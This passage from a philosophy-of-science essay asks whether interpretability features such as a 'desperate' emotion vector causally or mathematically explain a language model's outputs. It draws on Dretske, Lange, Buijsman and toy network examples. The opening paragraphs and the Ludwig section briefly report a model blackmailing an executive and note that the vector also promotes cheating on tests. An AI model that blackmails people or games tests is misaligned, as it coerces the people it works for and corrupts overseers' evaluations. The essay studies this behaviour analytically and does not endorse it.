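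They are right, however, that representing desperation differs from being desperate. The same vector was also active during the executive's pleas, and the model presumably didn't share the executive's desperation. We can explain the blackmail without attributing an emotion to the model by saying that it represented Alex as desperate and continued as a desperate character would. This explanation still requires that the vector represent desperation.

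### Does the content explain anything?

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave an example that casts doubt on whether content can explain behaviour at all. A soprano's high notes may shatter a glass, but they would do so even if her words were meaningless (*Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The activations in a network seem to work the same way, since later layers would multiply and add the same numbers whatever those numbers represented. Adding the "desperate" vector to a run in which nobody is desperate still changes the model's behaviour.

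Dretske's answer relies on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) explains it with a thermostat. A drop in temperature triggers the thermostat to turn on the heater, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater and not the washing machine. The structuring cause is whoever wired the thermostat to the heater.

Dretske thinks that learning can make an internal state cause a movement because of what the state indicates. Suppose an internal state C occurs only when a condition F holds, and an animal learns to make a movement M when C occurs, because M is useful when F holds. C then has the function of indicating F, which for Dretske is what it is to represent F. C can then misrepresent by occurring when F doesn't hold. The fact that C indicated F helps explain why C causes M, whereas the meaning of a soprano's words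 doesn't help explain why her high notes break glass.

Training could give a network a history of this kind. Suppose a later layer multiplies the score s = v·h by a weight u, and the result raises the model's prediction that a character will do something drastic. After each training example, a simple learning rule changes the weight by

Δu = η(y − p)s

where y is 1 if a drastic act follows and 0 if not, p is the probability the model gave it, and η sets the size of the step. Let s be 1 in passages about desperate characters and 0 elsewhere, and let the model start by predicting drastic acts with a probability of 20%. If they actually follow 60% of the passages about desperate characters, the weight initially grows by an average of 0.4η for each such passage. If they follow only 20%, the average change is zero. The weight therefore grows because s went together with desperation in texts where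 desperation was followed by drastic acts.

This story fits Anthropic's finding that the model largely inherits its emotion vectors from pretraining, when it learns to predict human-written text. But nobody has traced the history of the "desperate" vector in this way, and network training doesn't fully match Dretske's account. He starts with a state that already indicates something and then acquires a use, whereas training shapes what produces the state and what responds to it at the same time. He also requires the state to be a perfect indicator during learning, which is too strict for text.

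The training history may not support desperation over running out of options either. If the two always occurred together in the training texts, s would have tracked both, and the weight would have grown by the same amount. Researchers could investigate this by training small models on texts in which one occurs without the other, which is impossible to do with people.

Some theories of content appeal to structure instead of history. Williams and colleagues explain that internal states might represent a domain because relations among the states match relations in the domain. Language models do well by this standard. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, compared the layout of emotions inside Gemma-2-9B with people's ratings of how pleasant and arousing the emotions are, and found a significant match in 36 of its 42 layers. However,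 situations that provoke similar emotions may also be similar to each other, so states that represented the situations instead of the emotions could have much the same layout.

Ludwig makes two objections to Dretske that also apply here. One is that the same belief can lead to different behaviour. Someone who believes you have insulted them may insult you back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. If a state gets its content because learning made it cause one movement, that content can't explain the other behaviour it causes. The "desperate" vector also promotes different behaviours, including blackmail and cheating on tests. This objection seems less serious for a network than for Dretske's simple learners, because training adjusts the effects of each state in combination with many other states.

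Ludwig's deeper objection is that C acquires the function of indicating F only once it has come to cause M, so that function can't explain why it came to cause M. C came to cause M because it used to occur together with F. One reply is that citing the content still conveys this earlier fact, but Ludwig thinks we should then just cite the fact itself.

Using the label "desperate" to point to the vector's training history would be useful, since few people could describe that history in any other way. But the history would explain why the model has a state that promotes blackmail, not what the state did on a particular run. Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who has existed for only five minutes, whose actions we would still explain by their reasons. Similarly, a network that got exactly Claude's weights by chance would blackmail under the same conditions and respond to steering in the same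 way, even though its "desperate" vector would represent nothing on Dretske's account.

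## Explaining a network's output mathematically instead of causally

The explanations considered so far all give information about causes. But some scientific explanations seem to rest on mathematics instead, and a neural network is a piece of mathematics. If its outputs have mathematical explanations too, a decoded feature might help explain an output without causing it.

### Strawberries and bridges

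In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) argues that some explanations of physical facts are not causal. In Lange's example, a mother fails to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

Lange accepts that the numbers of strawberries and children are among the causes of her failure. She would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, so the numbers pass both Lewis's and Woodward's tests for causes. But he thinks the explanation works by showing that she could not have succeeded, in a stronger sense of "could not" than any causal law supports, rather than by describing causes. Even if the laws of nature were different, nobody could put 23 whole things into three equal groups.

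His other examples include the bridges of Königsberg. In 1735, the town had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and nobody could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Five bridges touched one area, and three touched each of the others. A walker who enters an area and leaves it uses two bridges, so every area needs an even number of bridges unless the walk starts or ends there. All four areas had an odd number, so the walk was impossible.

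An explanation can use mathematics and still be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* notes that nearly everyone accepts that mathematics can represent causes, for instance in explaining why Halley's comet has an orbit of 75 years. Physicists calculate the electric field near a long charged wire by adding up the contributions from every segment. The answer depends on the value of an integral, but Lange counts the explanation as causal because it describes how the causes of the field combine.

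Whether an explanation is causal or mathematical also depends on what it explains. Some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, perhaps because such cycles rarely coincide with those of their predators. This is a causal explanation of how cicadas came to have these cycles, because it cites natural selection. Lange thinks only a narrower fact has a distinctively mathematical explanation, namely that cicadas with prime cycles tend to suffer less from predators that also have regular cycles.

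### Running the explanation backwards

Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account also allows bad explanations. Suppose the mother did share her strawberries equally among three children. The same fact about division implies that she did not have 23, but the equal shares don't explain why. The reason may be that she only picked 21. Similarly, if somebody crossed every bridge in a town exactly once, it follows that at most two areas had an odd number of bridges, but the walk doesn't explain the town's layout.

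Craver and Povich compare this to the well-known problem of the flagpole and its shadow. One can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length, but the shadow does not explain the height. They argue that mathematics has no direction of its own, so the direction of these explanations must come from facts about nature, such as the mother's pile being the source of each child's share. On their view, mathematical necessity and causation are usually two aspects of one explanation.

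Povich (2020) reports in *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations* that Lange has replied that the empirical fact in a good explanation is part of the task or arrangement the question is about. Having 23 strawberries and three children is part of the task the mother attempts, but having shared the strawberries equally is not part of what it is to own a certain number of them. This gives the right answer about the examples, but it seems to depend heavily on how someone words the question.

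### Dependence without causation

Another approach extends Woodward's idea that explanations answer what-if questions to non-causal explanations. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, Woodward (2018) considers dropping the requirement that the answers describe what would happen under interventions, and also considers allowing explanations to use generalisations that hold for mathematical reasons.

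In *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Noncausal Explanations?*, Reutlinger defends a single theory on which both kinds of explanation work by showing how the thing to be explained depends counterfactually on something else. One of his two main examples is the explanation of why no one could walk through Königsberg crossing each of its seven bridges exactly once. If the town had lacked any one of those bridges, only two areas would have had an odd number of bridges, and the walk would have been possible.

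This means a feature could explain an answer without causing it, but the answer must still depend on the feature in some way.

### Networks as mathematical objects

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that we should understand explanations of machine-learning models in this non-causal way. His first reason is that researchers define and analyse a model as a mathematical function fitted to data. His second is that a model is software, which several recent philosophers treat as an abstract specification, separate from any computer that runs it. If a faulty chip produces the wrong output, the computer has failed to run the program properly, but the program itself has not changed. Buijsman concludes that, strictly speaking, there are causes in the computer but none in the model.

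He keeps most of Woodward's framework. He argues that changes to a model's input, data or internal values can meet Woodward's conditions on an intervention if we replace "causes" with a suitable kind of dependence. Explaining an output then means showing how it would have differed if, for example, the input or the training data had been different.

The problem of direction comes up again here. Some tools calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, and we can often work out facts about the training data from the finished model. So if we only look at which values go together, the inputs seem to depend on the outputs as well. Buijsman's solution is to use the order of execution, since any computer that runs the program has to work out the later values from the earlier ones.

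Buijsman is right that a mathematical fact, such as a function having the value 9 for the input (2, 3, 4), has no cause. But a model's answer on a particular occasion is an event, and if a faulty chip had changed it, the fault would be part of the explanation. Buijsman also acknowledges that his solution to the problem of direction relies on what happens when a physical computer runs the program.

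Lange's example of the charged wire is also a reason for doubt. Someone who explains a model's answer by multiplying activations by weights and adding the results uses mathematics to describe how the contributions combine. By Lange's standard, that looks like an ordinary causal explanation of the run.

### Attention weights and surgical interventions

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) also recommend non-causal explanations, but they do so because they think causal ones fail. They criticise explanations based on attention, the mechanism that lets a language model weight some words more than others. Researchers often explained an output by pointing to the words with the largest weights.

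Two studies from 2019 had cast doubt on this practice. One found very different sets of attention weights that led to the same output. The other zeroed out many of the weights, in some cases more than 90%, without changing the output. In response, a third study found that some of the tasks were so easy that the model didn't need attention. It also found that the weights could be changed much less if the altered model had to be one that training could produce.

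Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention weights cannot causally explain an output. Woodward requires interventions to be surgical, and they take this to mean that an experimenter must hold all other relevant variables fixed. They think this is impossible here because the weights depend on the calculations in earlier layers.

This asks for more than Woodward does. His conditions allow an intervention to change whatever lies between the cause and the effect. The dependence of the weights on earlier layers is not an obstacle either, since setting a variable by hand is meant to break its link to its usual causes, as with the barometer needle. Suppose an output is a weighted average of values from two words:

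output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂

where the attention weights a₁ and a₂ add up to 1.

| Values (v₁, v₂) | Output with weights (0.9, 0.1) | Output with weights (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| (5, 5) | 5 | 5 |

In each row, only the weights change and the values stay the same, so any difference in the output is due to the weights. Changing the weights changes the output in the top row but not in the bottom row. The experiments that left outputs unchanged are therefore evidence about causes, though only for the inputs and changes the researchers tested. Because the weights must add up to 1, an experimenter can't raise one alone but can change several together.

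In *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, Grimsley accepts that surgical interventions are possible on attention weights, but argues that the rest of the network has too many interconnected parts for them. However, an experimenter can still change one activation and run the later layers again, even if the number of parts makes it hard for a person to follow every dependence.

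Grimsley also holds that counterfactuals become unintelligible when surgical interventions are impossible. If that were true, it would also undermine Reutlinger's theory, one of the alternatives Grimsley considers promising.

### Mechanistic interpretability as a search for causes

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree with Buijsman that neural networks are mathematical objects. But they define mechanistic interpretability as a search for causal explanations, which describe, without gaps, the steps from a network's input to its output. They also require the explanations to be falsifiable, to refer to real entities, and to concern the model itself rather than the software system around it.

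Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare interpretability research to a natural science. Researchers know every weight in a network but still need experiments to understand it, and they can change any activation as precisely as they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adopt Harding's criteria for representation, including the requirement that the network use the information it represents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition describes what researchers in one field are looking for, so it can't by itself show that Buijsman is wrong about what networks are. But it does reveal a problem with explaining a network only by the function it computes. They distinguish an explanation that predicts the right outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's. For example, one network might add 2 and 3 and then add 4, while another adds 3 and 4 and then adds 2. Both compute the same function, so we can't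 tell from the function alone which explanation fits which network.

Buijsman can avoid this problem by counting the internal values as part of the mathematical object, and he does allow what-if questions about them. A defender of causal explanation can then point out that those values have physical counterparts. When a model runs, a chip stores each activation in a physical state, and later operations depend on that state. An experimenter who overwrites an activation changes that physical state and can observe the effects.

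Buijsman accepts that these processes are causal, so the remaining dispute is largely about whether "the model" refers to the program or to the computer running it. That makes little difference to whether a decoded feature explains an answer. On the causal reading, we ask whether changing the feature changes the answer, while on Buijsman's we ask whether the program computes the answer from the feature. The easiest way to find that out is usually to change the feature and run the program.

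### Can an unused feature explain an output mathematically?

Suppose a network takes a two-digit number and outputs its remainder after division by 3, so for the input 23 it outputs 2. One unit stores the number, and the network computes the remainder from that unit. A second unit stores whether the number is odd or even, and a third stores the sum of its digits, but no later step uses either.

| Unit | Value for 23 | Does this value mathematically fix the remainder? | Output after changing only this unit |
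|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 23 | Yes | 0, if set to 24 |
| Odd or even | odd | No, since 21 is odd and leaves 0 | 2, if set to even |
| Sum of digits | 5 | Yes | 2, if set to 6 |

A probe could read the input 23, its parity, and its remainder of 2. The parity and the remainder both follow mathematically from the input, but the remainder does not follow from the parity. Their common source does not make the parity an explanation of the remainder, just as one effect of a common cause does not explain another.

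The sum of the digits is a harder case. A number with digits a and b is

10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

and 9a is always divisible by 3, so the number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder. The output therefore does follow, with mathematical necessity, from the fact that the digits add up to 5.

As in the three-unit network, though, the input's digit sum explains the output and the unit that records the sum does not, because setting that unit to 6 leaves the output at 2.

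The same conclusion follows from the counterfactual theories, because the output does not depend on the digit-sum unit. It also follows from Buijsman's test, because the network doesn't use the unit's value to compute the output, even if it computes that value first.

Lange's account is more vulnerable, because it relies on necessity. Given how the network is wired, an input with 5 in the digit-sum unit is as certain to produce 2 as the mother is to fail with 23 strawberries. Lange could reply that the unit's value isn't part of the task in question, but the natural reason for leaving it out is that the network performs the task without it.

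Buijsman mentions another kind of theory, on which we explain things by bringing many cases under one pattern. Such an explanation need not cover what would happen if anything changed. The digit-sum unit would do well by this standard, since the output is 0 whenever the unit holds a multiple of 3. But a reliable barometer also brings many storms under one pattern. And the pattern here comes from the input's digits, so it would still hold if somebody deleted the unit.

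Unused features can play a modest role in explanation. Woodward also considers explanations that work by identifying what is irrelevant. Suppose a second network is the same except that its third unit stores random numbers. The two networks always give the same output because neither uses that unit. This is a good explanation that mentions an unused feature, but it explains why the outputs match, not why they are 2.

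### A limit set by the size of a layer

Mathematical explanations are more useful when the question is why a network can't do something. One of Buijsman's examples concerns fairness. Suppose we want a classifier to flag the same share of people in two groups, and also to be equally accurate in both groups, for people who have a certain disease and for people who don't. Let b be the share of a group with the disease. If the classifier flags a share t of the people with the disease and clears a share n of everyone else, the share of the group that it flags is

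bt + (1 − b)(1 − n)

For two groups in which the disease has frequencies b₁ and b₂, these shares differ by

(b₁ − b₂)(t + n − 1)

With b₁ = 0.5, b₂ = 0.2, t = 0.9 and n = 0.8, the classifier flags 55% of one group and 34% of the other. Whatever the training method, this difference disappears only if the disease is equally common in both groups, or if t + n = 1, in which case the classifier flags healthy and sick people at the same rate and is useless.

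The size of a layer can set a similar limit. Suppose a network has to output (1, 0, 0) for input A, (0, 1, 0) for input B and (0, 0, 1) for input C. Its hidden layer has only two activations, and each output value is a weighted sum of those two, with no constant added. However long the network trains, it will get at least one output wrong.

The reason is that any three vectors with two entries each are linearly related. For some numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃, not all of them zero,

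c₁h_A + c₂h_B + c₃h_C = 0

where h_A, h_B and h_C are the hidden activations for the three inputs. The outputs are weighted sums of these activations, so they must obey the same equation. But for the required outputs, the left-hand side comes to (c₁, c₂, c₃), which is not zero. For example, if the hidden activations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the third is the sum of the other two. If the network gets A and B right, its output for C must then be (1, 1, 0).

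This resembles the strawberry case. Whoever gave the layer two activations helped to cause the failure, but the explanation works by showing that no choice of weights could have succeeded. We can also use it to answer what-if questions. The network could have produced all three outputs with a third activation, or with two activations if a non-linear step followed the weighted sums. To see how two could be enough, suppose the hidden activations for A, B and C are vectors of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart, and each weighted sum measures how far the activations lie along one of these vectors. The sums for A are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative numbers with zero gives (1, 0, 0). The same works for B and C.

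The failure therefore depends on the number of activations and on the output being linear, and we can explain it by citing these two facts, without mentioning any feature that a probe might find in the layer. Similar reasoning explains why linear probes did badly at reading the colours of discs from Othello-GPT, but it doesn't explain why the network predicted a particular move.

The limit also explains only why some output must be wrong. It doesn't explain why this network got C wrong instead of A, or why it produced (1, 1, 0) on a given run. To explain that, we would have to look at the weights it learned and the activations it computed on that run.
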